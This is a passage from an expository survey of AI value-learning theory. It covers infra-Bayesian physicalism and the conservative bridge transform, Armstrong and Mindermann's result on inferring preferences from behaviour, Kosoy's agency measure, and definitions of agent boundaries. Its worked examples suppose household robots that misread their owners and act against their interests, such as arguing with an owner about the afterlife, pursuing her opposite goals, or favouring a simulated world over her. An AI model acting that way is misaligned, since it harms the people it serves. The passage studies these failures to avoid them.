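A third possibility is that apparent preferences for death reflect beliefs about what follows it. An agent making this choice has never died before, so a reasonable prior leaves some probability for an afterlife. Suppose the agent for whom both rooms are pleasant believes that dying leads to the red room with probability 0.6 and to nothing with probability 0.4. Its expected loss from dying is $0.6\cdot 2+0.4\cdot 10=5.2$, so it prefers death to the green room, which has a loss of 6. This explanation fits the choice, but it is wrong about someone who expects no afterlife and wants the pain to stop. A robot that learned her values this way might try to change her mind about the afterlife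 instead of relieving her pain.

The last response was to accept the principle. Kosoy and Appel considered an AI that has learned a user's loss function over a cellular automaton and acts on the monotone translation of it. They argued that the results would be close to what the user wants in all probable scenarios. The AI could go wrong if its only options were to destroy everything or bring about a future worse than that, but something must already have gone badly wrong for it to face that choice. It could also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some terrible, though they saw little incentive for this with a single user. An AI that served both Alice and Bob, however, might make a separate world for each and fail to count atrocities against a copy of Bob in Alice's world. Kosoy and Appel presented this argument as preliminary and said they may have overlooked other failures.

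The critic who devised the ice cream example rejects this defence and thinks the problem extends beyond physicalism. Suppose each additional exact copy of a person who is tortured adds less badness than the one before, with total badness growing, for example, as the square root of the number of copies. An agent that assumes a million hidden copies are already suffering would count torturing one more as only about 0.0005 times as bad as torturing the first. It would not assume there are hidden copies of a child enjoying an ice cream, because those would be good. Kosoy replies that the argument depends on hypotheses under which anything might be running somewhere, and that infra-Bayesianism does not require them. Physicalism allowed them because they made beliefs behave well when an agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. She conjectures that this good behaviour matters for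 learning, but does not know whether it is necessary. A year after the original work, she still called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

### The conservative bridge transform

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by changing which beliefs count as hypotheses. The mathematics is Kosoy's, and Ogren wrote the exposition and proofs. A computationalist hypothesis is an ultracontribution $\Theta$ on pairs $(y,\alpha)$ that gives weight only to pairs with $y\in\alpha$ and satisfies

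$$\chi_{\mathrm{el}_\Gamma}(s\times\mathrm{id}_{2^\Gamma})_*\,\Theta\subseteq\Theta\qquad\text{for every } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma.$$

The second condition applies the original transform's test to $\Theta$ itself, so swapping one member of $\alpha$ for another must never produce a pair the robot had excluded. The robot therefore cannot be sure of a program's output unless the universe runs the program. Kosoy's informal reading is that if one program's output determines whether another runs, the first must run too, and that logically equivalent programs run together or not at all. Neither condition requires smaller sets $\alpha$ to always be possible.

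The conservative bridge transform produces such hypotheses from joint beliefs about computations and physics. It starts with the result of the original transform and keeps only the maximal members, those whose $\alpha$ can't be enlarged and whose weight can't be increased without leaving the set. It then applies every $s$ to them and deletes any pairs in which $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$. Finally, it adds mixtures, limits and contributions with lower weights, so that the result is an ultracontribution. Kosoy describes the effect as a postulate that a program doesn't run unless the beliefs contain a reason it must.

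In the hall lamp example, the original transform allowed sixteen triples of an actual remainder, a set $\alpha$ and a lamp state, but the conservative transform allows only five. If the lamp is dark, $\alpha$ is $\{X,Y,Z\}$ and the actual remainder can be any of the three. If it is lit, $\alpha$ is $\{X,Y\}$ and the remainder is one of those two. A robot that sees a dark lamp is now certain that the universe is not computing the remainder.

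Ogren proves, for finite sets, that the conservative transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis, that applying it again changes nothing, and that every computationalist hypothesis can be produced this way. Intersections and finite mixtures of computationalist hypotheses are also computationalist. According to Kosoy, the intersection of hypotheses in the original theory was not always a valid hypothesis. Ogren regards these properties of computationalist hypotheses as weak evidence that the concept is natural.

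The robot loses the guarantee that a more informative belief will never introduce a new possibility. Suppose a program returns 1 or 2, and the robot knows nothing about its output or any physical effect it might have. The conservative transform makes the robot certain that the program is not running. If the robot then learns that the output is 1, it becomes certain that the program is running, which it had just ruled out. A more detailed description of the world can have the same effect. A robot that describes the house without its lamps can be certain that a program is not running, then become certain that it is running after adding the lamps to the description. Kosoy and Appel expected the simple repair to have this drawback in 2021. The newer construction is similar to that repair, but adds a step that makes its results satisfy the conditions for a hypothesis.

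The change also leaves the asymmetry in what an agent can learn. Kosoy thinks an agent can still learn that a program is running but can never confidently learn that one is not, and that this will limit any learning guarantees. The robot's confidence that nobody is suffering inside the kitchen wall therefore comes from a default assumption, not from evidence. Some earlier results need new proofs. Ogren notes that several proofs in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* use monotonicity, and leaves a non-monotonic treatment of quantum mechanics to later work.

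The change works as intended for the painful green room. Suppose only entering the red room makes $R$ run, and only entering the green room makes $G$ run. The losses are then the original 5, 2, 9 and 6. The agent enters only the red room if it can, refuses a small payment to enter both, and would rather experience nothing than enter only the green room.

This depends on the agent's hypotheses. If a hypothesis leaves open whether a distant machine is already running $G$, the agent assumes that it is, and entering only the red room scores 6 again. Suppose the agent gives weight one half to this hypothesis and one half to a hypothesis without such a machine. Entering only the red room then scores $\frac12\cdot 6+\frac12\cdot 2=4$, while entering both rooms scores 6 under either hypothesis. The agent still avoids the green room, but the difference between the two scores shrinks as it gives more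 weight to the distant machine. The conservative transform can therefore express an aversion to suffering, but how much the aversion influences the agent depends on its prior.

### Having the same values

The main advantage of the new domain for value learning is that all agents share it. Ogren argues that a rigorous account of alignment must first define what it means for two agents to have the same values, and that this is trivial for physicalist agents because they have the same values if they have the same loss function.

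This is an advantage over the averaged utility function $U'$, which had no common domain for the robot and its owner. But equality is too strict a standard, because doubling every loss changes no choices. Under the original transform, even the last two columns of the table lead to the same choices. A selfish loss function also refers to the agent's own source code, so Kosoy and Appel let $L$ take the code as a further argument, which distinguishes "maximise my own happiness" from "maximise Alice's happiness". If the owner wants to be comfortable and the robot copies her loss function but puts its own code in it, the robot will pursue its own comfort. To pursue hers, it must keep her code in the function, so it must first find out which computation she is.

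A deeper objection is that people may value things other than computations. Kosoy acknowledges that the theory settles the right ontology for values by asserting that it consists of pairs $(y,\alpha)$, and then translates other ontologies into it. Suppose the owner treasures a table that her grandfather built, and the robot burns it and leaves an exact replica. A physicalist loss function can count this as a loss, because a history in which the table burns is a different computation from one in which it doesn't. But if the robot simulates the entire house, with its history, the original table and a happy owner, the loss function cannot treat this simulation as less real than the house she lives in.

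Kosoy and Appel's translation of preferences about a cellular automaton makes this problem worse. It counts only the best history that the universe runs, so a single simulation of an ideal world would minimize the loss and leave the robot no further reason to help its actual owner. This defect comes from the translation, not the domain. Kosoy says that a loss function could instead add up contributions from many programs, although she considers the minimum less extreme. With a sum, the owner would still count, but her interests would compete with those of every simulated person the robot could create. Kosoy presents these assumptions as directions for investigation. She does not propose building a powerful AI on them now, and says that researchers are not close to the confidence they would need.

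## Inferring what an agent wants from what it does

Given a common domain for values, the robot knows what kind of function its owner's values are, but it still has to infer the specific function from what she does. Suppose it has already located her in the world, which is a separate problem, and knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that will never arise.

Even this is not enough to determine what she wants. A utility function could give 1 to every history in which she acts as her policy dictates and 0 to every other history. Her policy scores 1 in any environment, so it is optimal for this function whatever she believes about the world. If she locked herself out, this function implies that she wanted to be locked out. The same construction makes a rock's behavior optimal for a utility function that rewards lying still.

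### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) makes the difficulty precise. The owner acts in a world with known states and transition probabilities, and her policy $\dot\pi$ picks an action in each state. A reward function $R$ gives each combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1. A planner $p$ takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of a person's rationality and biases. The pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with her behaviour if $p(R)=\dot\pi$. The observer already knows the policy and the world perfectly, so more data cannot help.

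Their first theorem is that for every policy $\dot\pi$ and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof is simply that a planner can ignore the reward function it is given and always return $\dot\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward is harmless because it doesn't change the agent's choices. Two reward functions may also lead to the same behaviour in one house and different behaviour in another, but an observer can tell them apart by watching an optimal agent in enough houses. Watching the owner in more houses does not resolve the ambiguity here, because the planner that ignores its input fits her behaviour in all of them.

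Not knowing the reward function also exposes the robot to high regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible. Suppose the robot can either tidy the desk or leave it alone. If it tidies, the owner may value tidying at −1 and leaving at 1, so its regret is 2. If it flips a fair coin to decide, its expected reward under those values is 0 and its expected regret is 1, which is the lowest worst-case regret it can achieve.

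### Why simplicity does not pick out the true pair

Scientists face a similar problem when they fit a curve to data, because infinitely many curves pass through the same points. They usually choose a simple one. The robot could likewise choose the simplest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. They then construct three absurd pairs that are very simple by this measure.

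One pair combines the planner that always returns $\dot\pi$ with a reward of zero everywhere, which would mean that the owner wants nothing and acts from habit. Another combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever action her policy picks and 0 for the rest. This would mean that she always wants to do exactly what she does. The last pair reverses both the greedy planner and its reward, which would mean that she dislikes everything she does and always chooses the worst option.

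All three are short for the same reason. A little extra code turns the true pair into the policy by applying the planner to the reward, and a little more turns the policy into any of the absurd pairs. If these conversions never add more than $c$ bits in the programming language used to measure length, each absurd pair is within $c$ bits of the shortest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this result for every language that meets that condition. The condition matters because someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name.

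They also prove that if $(p,R)$ fits the owner's behavior, a pair with the reward $-R$ fits it too and is about as short. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then $-p(-R)=p(R)=\dot\pi$. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes an owner who pursues her goals fairly well from one who has the opposite goals and is systematically terrible at pursuing them. A robot that relied on simplicity could infer the opposite of her real goals and work against her.

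These propositions do not show that a simplicity prior would choose an absurd pair. If $c$ is 20 bits, the true pair could be 20 bits shorter than an absurd one, and a prior that halves the weight for every extra bit would favour the true pair by a factor of about a million. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also conjecture, and argue informally, that any pair people would accept as a reasonable account of someone is much longer than the shortest pair.

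One of their arguments uses an experiment on anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to encode the size of every such bias, but her policy already contains this information, since the biases show in what she does. The pair adds the line between bias and preference, and they argue that this line takes many bits because people draw it differently. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and the order of questions changes how a person describes her own values. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule and not found one.

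However, disagreement over where to divide the planner from the goals does not show that every acceptable division needs a long description. If a planner and a set of goals really produce the owner's behaviour, the shortest program for her policy may work by combining them, and the true pair would then be about as short as any other. The conjecture is plausible but much less secure than the propositions.

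Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the zero-reward pair stays near the minimum even when the measure includes running time, because the pair runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward fails because each absurd pair has one trivial part. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about planners or rewards that the observer cannot get from behaviour. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

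### Kosoy's agency measure

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* takes the opposite view, that behaviour can reveal the goal of an agent that pursues it well enough. Kosoy's proposal is an agency measure, a number for how far a policy is explained by the pursuit of a simple goal. She calls it ADAM, for Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, and tentatively defines it as

$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\Big(\min_{\pi'\,:\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]}K(\pi')\;-\;K(U,M)\Big).$$

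$U$ is a candidate goal, a computable utility function that assigns each infinite history a number between 0 and 1. $M$ is a universal machine, which represents the agent's initial beliefs because it determines the Solomonoff prior $\zeta_M$. The minimum is the length of the shortest policy $\pi'$ that achieves at least as much expected utility as $\pi$ under those beliefs. $K(U,M)$ is the length of the shortest joint description of the goal and the machine. The supremum is the largest difference between these two lengths over all choices of goal and beliefs, or the least upper bound if no choice attains it.

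Suppose one goal for the owner, together with a machine, takes 500 bits to describe, and no policy shorter than 5,000 bits pursues it as well as she does. Then $g$ is at least $5{,}000-500=4{,}500$. Suppose also that her own policy is 6,000 bits long. A contrived goal that rewards her exact behaviour has to contain that policy, so it also takes about 6,000 bits. Her policy pursues this goal perfectly, so the shortest policy that does so is at most 6,000 bits long, and $g$ is about zero.

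The other absurd accounts fail too. If she wants nothing, every policy does equally well, including one a few bits long, so the difference is again about zero. If she wants the opposite of her apparent goal, standing still is a very short policy that serves the opposite goal better than her efforts do. A rock cannot score much above zero for any goal, because its policy is so short.

None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which lets the planner vary freely. Kosoy holds the planner fixed by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility under a Solomonoff prior as well as it can. The policy need not be perfect, because the measure depends only on how hard the policy is to match. By Armstrong and Mindermann's standards this is a normative assumption, and nothing in the owner's behaviour proves it, so the disagreement is about whether it is a good assumption.

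Kosoy designed the measure partly to improve on Shane Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as expected reward across all environments. That definition treats the reward as something the agent observes, so it cannot credit an agent that is good at achieving something else, as *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* points out. It also depends on the choice of universal machine, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) concludes that this makes it entirely subjective. By contrast, changing the reference machine for $g$ changes the score by at most a constant.

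Kosoy says that this and three other properties are easy to check. AIXI's policy has an infinite score, because no program matches it. A computable policy never scores much more than its own length, so $g$ roughly counts the bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. Computable policies can have arbitrarily high scores.

Kosoy conjectures that a random process cannot, on average, produce policies that score much higher than the length of the program describing the process. She also lists variants that replace the shortest matching policy with the probability that a random policy performs as well. She does not know whether these variants agree with $g$ up to a constant.

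### Short programs that optimise well

A commenter on the agenda argued that the measure can give powerful agents low scores. Consider a program that takes a goal $U$ and a number $n$, searches through plans and possible environments for up to $n$ computing steps, and acts on the best plan it finds. Its length is about $C+K(U)+K(n)$, where $C$ is the length of the search code. $K(n)$ can be tiny even when $n$ is enormous, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions.

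If the search code takes 400 bits and the number takes 20, the program for a 500-bit goal is 920 bits long. Its score for that goal is at most 420, although it may pursue the goal far better than the owner pursues hers. Other goals are unlikely to raise the score much. A longer goal subtracts more from the score. If the goal is shorter, inserting it into the same search code gives a shorter program that should pursue it at least as well. The commenter offered this last step as a heuristic and did not think it held for every goal.

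The same program could lower the owner's score. If a 920-bit search pursues her goal as well as she does, then a policy under 5,000 bits can match her, and her score for that goal falls from 4,500 to at most 420. This is because a policy is never much longer than the planner and goal that produce it, a fact that Armstrong and Mindermann also use.

Kosoy agrees with the objection, so she regards the present measure as a toy model. A realistic version would include the amount of computation required in its measure of complexity, so that a search that runs longer than the age of the universe would not count as a simple competitor. She wants to base it on a "frugal" universal prior, a simplicity prior that an agent could use with a feasible amount of computation. Finding one is among the agenda's open problems.

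### Whether optimal behaviour determines the goal

A high score shows that some goal explains a policy well, but the robot needs to know which goal. Kosoy first assumes that the robot knows the owner's prior $\zeta$, which gives a simpler measure

$$g_0(\pi)=\sup_U\Big(\min_{\pi'\,:\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U]}K(\pi')-K(U)\Big).$$

The candidates for her utility function are those that reach the supremum or come close. For a rock there is no reason to expect them to agree. For a highly agentic policy they might, and in the ideal case of an infinite score Kosoy proposed a precise conjecture. Two bounded functions $u$ and $v$ are locally equivalent if around every history $x$ there is a neighbourhood in which

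$$u(y)=\alpha v(y)+\beta$$

for some $\alpha>0$ and some $\beta$. A neighbourhood of $x$ contains all histories that share a long enough beginning with it, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ may differ from one neighbourhood to another. The conjecture was that if one policy is the AIXI policy for two computable utility functions, the two are locally equivalent.

The relation has to be linear because other transformations can change an agent's preferences between gambles. For example, squaring a utility function with values between 0 and 1 leaves its best outcomes unchanged but can reverse a choice between gambles. An agent with utilities 0, 0.5 and 0.9 for three outcomes prefers a certain 0.5 to even odds of 0 and 0.9, which average 0.45. After squaring, the certain outcome is worth 0.25 and the gamble 0.405, so the agent prefers the gamble.

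The same commenter suggested that changing the utility of situations the agent avoids might make no difference to its behaviour, and this refutes the conjecture. Suppose the owner never goes sailing. Take her utility function and set it to zero for every history in which she does. Staying ashore is still optimal, but the new function is constant over all sailing trips while the old one may rank them, so the two are not locally equivalent. Kosoy accepted that the conjecture as stated was false and suggested four repairs:

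- let utility depend only on observations, not on actions;
- use instrumental reward functions, which depend only on how the world would respond to the agent from now on;
- compare the two functions only on histories that the policy can produce;
- require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take.

She was unsure about two of them. A robot meant to pursue its owner's goals better than the owner can will do things the owner would not, so it needs to know the owner's utilities for histories that the owner's policy cannot produce. She also did not see how to extend the requirement of optimality after unchosen actions to agents with finite scores.

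Another commenter found a counterexample to the repair that restricts utility to observations. In each round the agent presses one of two buttons and then sees a green or a red light, after an initial light. Let $k$ be the number of green lights before the first red one. The two utility functions are

$$U_1=1-2^{-k},\qquad U_2=1-3^{-k},$$

and both equal 1 if the light is always green. The agent gives probability 3/4 to an environment where the first light is green and afterwards the left button always produces green and the right button red. After $n$ green lights, pressing left leaves the expected value of $U_1$ at most $\tfrac58\cdot2^{-n}$ below 1, and pressing right leaves it at least $\tfrac34\cdot2^{-n}$ below. For $U_2$ the corresponding figures are $\tfrac12\cdot3^{-n}$ and $\tfrac34\cdot3^{-n}$. Always pressing left is therefore optimal for both.

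Yet near the history of endless green lights, local equivalence would require a single $\alpha$ such that $2^{-n}=\alpha\,3^{-n}$ for every large $n$, and no such $\alpha$ exists. The difference matters to a robot that can offer new choices. For example, the robot might offer a choice between a guarantee of exactly two green lights and a gamble that gives endless green with probability 0.6 and exactly one green light otherwise. The gamble is better under $U_1$, 0.8 to 0.75, but the guarantee is better under $U_2$, about 0.89 to 0.87.

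This counterexample leaves the question open, because "always press left" is a very short policy with a low score. The commenter suspected that the problem persists for policies with an infinite score but had no example.

The robot also does not know the owner's prior, and her behaviour may not separate it from her utilities. If she always carries an umbrella, she may give rain a probability of 0.2 and getting wet a disutility of 10, or she may give them 0.4 and 5. The product is 2 either way. Kosoy suggests that the robot should try to recover only this product. That is enough to predict her behaviour, but a robot that uses its own forecast to work out what is best for her also needs to know the disutility. Suppose the robot gives rain a probability of 0.1, and carrying the umbrella has a disutility of 0.8. If getting wet has a disutility of 10, its expected disutility is 1 and she should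 take the umbrella. If it has a disutility of 5, its expected disutility is 0.5 and she should leave the umbrella at home.

### When the person is biased

Fixing the planner as a maximiser can make the measure count a person's systematic faults among her values. Suppose the owner smokes and wishes she didn't. Without cigarettes, her goal takes 500 bits and the shortest policy that matches her takes 5,000, for a score of 4,500. Including cigarettes adds 30 bits to the goal. But she is resourceful about getting them (she knows which shops open late and keeps a packet in the shed), so suppose the shortest policy that matches her on the enlarged goal takes 5,200 bits. The score rises to $5{,}200-530=4{,}670$. The measure therefore counts cigarettes among the things she values, and the robot buys her some.

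A goal that includes a fixed quirk can score the same as one that leaves it out. For example, if paying more for chocolate after seeing a large number takes 100 bits to describe, whether as a habit or as a desire, then including it in the goal gives $5{,}100-600=4{,}500$, the same score as without it.

Kosoy doubts that irrationality is a fundamental fact about human preferences. People recognise irrational behaviour as irrational, and learning about it makes them behave differently unless the stakes are too small for them to bother. This helps with the chocolate example, because the owner's policy includes what she would do after someone explained anchoring to her. If she would then stop overpaying, a goal that includes overpaying predicts her behaviour badly. It helps less with the cigarettes, because she already knows that smoking is irrational.

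Who explains a choice to people can also affect which answer they consider rational. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a study of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's answers conflict with expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side.

Kosoy's broader reply is that asking whether an AI is aligned with a person already assumes that the person has more or less well-defined values. She compares such values to the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astronomy although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. The comparison is a reason to look for a person's utility function, but it doesn't settle whether the cigarettes belong in it.

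A less demanding choice is a planner that makes random errors. Much of inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour, assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often but not always. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, adapt a framework from this field into a measure that, unlike Kosoy's, comes with algorithms for computing it. In their example, a mouse moves left or right, to whichever side has the cheese. They represent the cheese's position, the mouse's movement and whether it gets the cheese as variables in a causal model. They then work out what behaviour to expect if the mouse is trying to get the cheese, and measure how well this predicts what it does. They can apply the measure to a known utility function or search through a class of them.

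Random error models carelessness reasonably well but bias poorly. Armstrong and Mindermann note that when a person makes the same mistake repeatedly, an observer who assumes she is noisily rational (rational apart from random error) concludes that she wanted the result. They see more promise in a planner that starts out noisily rational and then adapts to a person's systematic errors.

They also consider looking inside the agent, at the algorithm that produces its actions. For example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he is betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his manner that she will probably lose. These opposite goals lead to the same action, but through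 different algorithms.

An observer who could read Alice's algorithm would still need to know which part represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner. Kosoy likewise intends the policy in her alignment proposal to cover more than visible behaviour. She speculates that a later version of the measure would treat some of a person's mental life as inputs and outputs.

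## Deciding which part of the world is the agent

Before any method can infer goals from a policy, someone must decide what counts as the system's inputs and outputs. Drawing the system's boundary differently can change which goals fit its behaviour.

Suppose the household robot's owner has a poor memory and relies on a notebook with entries such as "ring Ruth on her day off". Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a notebook used like this can be part of a person's mind. If the robot draws the agent's boundary at her skin, the notebook is an input, and the robot may conclude that she wants to carry out whatever the notebook says. It could then satisfy that supposed desire by adding easy tasks to the notebook. If the boundary includes the notebook, the robot concludes that she wants to keep in touch with Ruth.

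A soldier guards a bridge because an officer ordered him to. A helpful robot that treats the soldier alone as the agent might infer that he wants to avoid punishment and get home, so it would arrange a transfer. If it instead treated the whole chain of command as the agent, it might infer that the agent wants to hold the bridge, so it would bring ammunition.

In a company, the agent might be the whole firm or just its sales department. If the department gives large discounts, its behaviour suggests that it wants as many contracts as possible, while the firm's behaviour suggests that it wants profit. A robot that learned the department's goal would sell below cost to win contracts.

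In the last case, the owner and a human assistant write letters together, finishing each other's sentences. The owner is blunt, and the assistant adds courtesies. A robot that treats the pair as one agent infers a taste for courteous letters, while a robot that considers only the owner's part infers that she likes short letters and tolerates the courtesies. After the assistant retires, the first robot will keep adding courtesies to her letters.

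### Statistical boundaries

One way to look for a boundary is to ask which variables separate the inside of a system from the outside. Judea Pearl introduced the relevant concept, the Markov blanket, in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). A set of variables $B$ is a Markov blanket between internal variables $I$ and external variables $X$ if

$$P(I,X\mid B)=P(I\mid B)\,P(X\mid B).$$

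In other words, anyone who knows $B$ learns nothing more about the inside by also observing the outside. The neuroscientist Karl Friston treats such a blanket as the boundary of a living thing. He divides the blanket into sensory variables, through which the outside affects the inside, and active variables, through which the inside affects the outside.

In the notebook case, Ruth's employer draws up a rota that sets her day off. The notebook's owner writes the day down, later reads the entry, and rings Ruth because of what she remembers reading. Suppose each variable (rota, day off, entry, memory and call) depends only on the one before it. Then the entry and the call form a Markov blanket around the owner's memory, and the day off and the call form one around the memory and the entry together. The equation holds for both boundaries, so it doesn't determine whether the notebook is part of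 its owner.

The answer also depends on which variables the model contains. If Ruth sometimes texts a reminder and the model leaves this out, the notebook entry no longer separates the owner's memory from Ruth's day off. Adding the text message to the blanket restores the separation, although nothing in the house has changed. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues make a related criticism in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). They distinguish Pearl's blankets, which are features of a model, from the physical boundaries that Friston's work describes, and argue that the mathematics alone does not justify inferring the second from the first.

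### Would the system adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects, and uses experiments instead of correlations to identify them. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly stops the water, but it is not an agent by this definition because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

The paper's main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability $0.75\cdot0.9+0.25\cdot0.1=0.7$. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, going right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn this will go left.

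The experimenter checks two conditions to decide whether a variable is one of the mouse's goals. First, the mouse's decision rule must respond to changes in how the variable comes about, even when the variable has no further effects. Second, that response must disappear when the mouse's decision no longer affects anything. Getting the cheese meets both conditions. The mouse's position fails the first, because the decision rule stops responding to how slippery the ice is once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

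The soldier example shows how much the test's result depends on the model. Suppose the variables are the officer's order, the soldier's position and whether the army holds the bridge. The experimenter makes guarding the bridge useless and tells everyone. The officer changes the order, but the soldier's rule is still "obey", so the test identifies the officer as the agent. If the model leaves out the order, the soldier's position seems to respond directly to the usefulness of guarding, and the test identifies him as an agent who wants to hold the bridge. If the model includes both the order and whether the soldier is punished, the test shows that he would disobey if obedience led to punishment, so it identifies him as an agent with his own goal. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that which variables count as decisions or goals depends on which variables are in the model.

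A similar choice is whether to count the process that created a system as part of the agent. A thermostat would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, so it is not an agent by this definition. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same goes for most policies produced by reinforcement learning, which adapt only if someone retrains them. Kenton and colleagues recommend including the creation process for many purposes. Including it in the owner's case would be risky, because natural selection helped create her, and Soares's example of contraception shows that she need not share its "goals".

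The method provably recovers every decision, every goal and the agent each belongs to, under five assumptions. These require, among other things, that the agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way, which a robot cannot do with the variables in its owner's life.

The method also assumes that no two agents share a goal. When a human and a robot both act to maximise the human's utility, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It would also treat the owner and her assistant as one agent if both cared only about getting a reply. This is awkward for value learning, because a robot that adopts its owner's goals can no longer use the method to distinguish itself from her. Kenton and colleagues hope to separate such agents by adding a condition on what each one remembers.

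### Goal or mechanism?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask which of two explanations better predicts what a system does. Their starting point is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people sometimes explain a thing by its mechanism and sometimes by its beliefs and desires. A device is a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent is a goal together with a policy that usually takes the best action for it, with some rate of error. Let $M_d$ be the probability that a weighted mixture of devices gives to the system's actions, and $M_g$ the probability that a mixture of agents gives to them. If both explanations start out equally likely, then

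$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{history})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

Suppose an insurance company raises or lowers its premium each week for ten weeks, and a robot considers four equally likely goals the company might have, one of which is profit. The company makes the profitable move every week, while each of the other goals fits its move in only five weeks. If all error rates are equally likely at the start, the formulas in *Agents and Devices* give $M_g\approx0.023$, the probability of these moves if the company is an agent. The corresponding probability if it is a device is $M_d$. Assume a device reacts only to a rival's latest move. If the rival raised its premium five times and lowered it five times, and the company's response was split three to two in both cases, then $M_d=1/3600$. Starting from even odds, the company is an agent with probability 0.99. But if the profitable move was always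 to copy the rival, $M_d$ rises to $1/36$ and the probability falls to 0.45, because "copy the rival" explains the company's moves about as well as a desire for profit.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a small grid with four balloons, each a possible goal. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The method still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It classified a triangle that ran in circles as a device, and did the same for one that turned whenever it met a wall. However, the method could not consider "avoid walls", the most natural goal for that last triangle, because the only goals it included were the four balloons.

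The formula also assumes that someone has already identified the system. The robot could apply it to the sales department, with discounts as the actions, and get 0.99 again for the goal of more contracts. This result would not conflict with the one for the company, since the two explain different actions. The robot could not tell from either result which boundary to use.

Kenton and colleagues raise two other objections. A system that makes a single yes-or-no choice leaves almost nothing for a goal to explain. And because the formula is based only on what a system actually did, it can count lucky behaviour as agency, as with the rock in the pipe.

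The choice of prior also causes problems. Under a Solomonoff prior, the devices include a program that takes any goal and pursues it, so describing a system by its goals can never be much shorter than describing it as a device. Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs are simple for a similar reason. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises computing time. Almost everything might then look like an agent, so they would compensate by doubling the penalty for the length of the goal.

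### Degrees of goal-directedness

Later work mostly measures how goal-directed a system is. MacDermott and colleagues' measure uses random guessing as its baseline, so a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores one bit, and one that does so 80% of the time scores about 0.28. The causal model already specifies which variable is the mouse's decision, so the score doesn't identify which part of the world is the agent. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) builds on Orseau and colleagues' comparison, accounts for a policy's internals, and moves beyond small grids to more complex environments.

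*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) counts a machine as an agent if we can consistently interpret its internal states as the beliefs of something solving a decision problem with hidden states. Even a machine with no outputs can then have "actions", although they exist only in the interpretation. The definition might suit a paralysed person, who has goals but cannot act on them, though it also makes agency depend less on what a system does to the world.

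*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition and argues that neither behavioural tests nor tests of a system's internals offer a good way to distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it. For example, a company that has only had customers under sixty may want profit, or it may want profit from customers under sixty. The paper proposes that researchers study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations, rather than rely only on explanations modelled on human psychology.

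### Many boundaries at once

If every definition leaves some freedom in where to put the boundary, we can study all the possible boundaries together. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds as a triple $(A,E,\cdot)$, where $A$ is a set of options for the agent, $E$ is a set of states of the environment, and $a\cdot e$ is the world that results from option $a$ in state $e$. A frame is thus a table of worlds with a row for each option and a column for each state. Each frame is one way to separate an agent from its environment, and the same world can have many frames.

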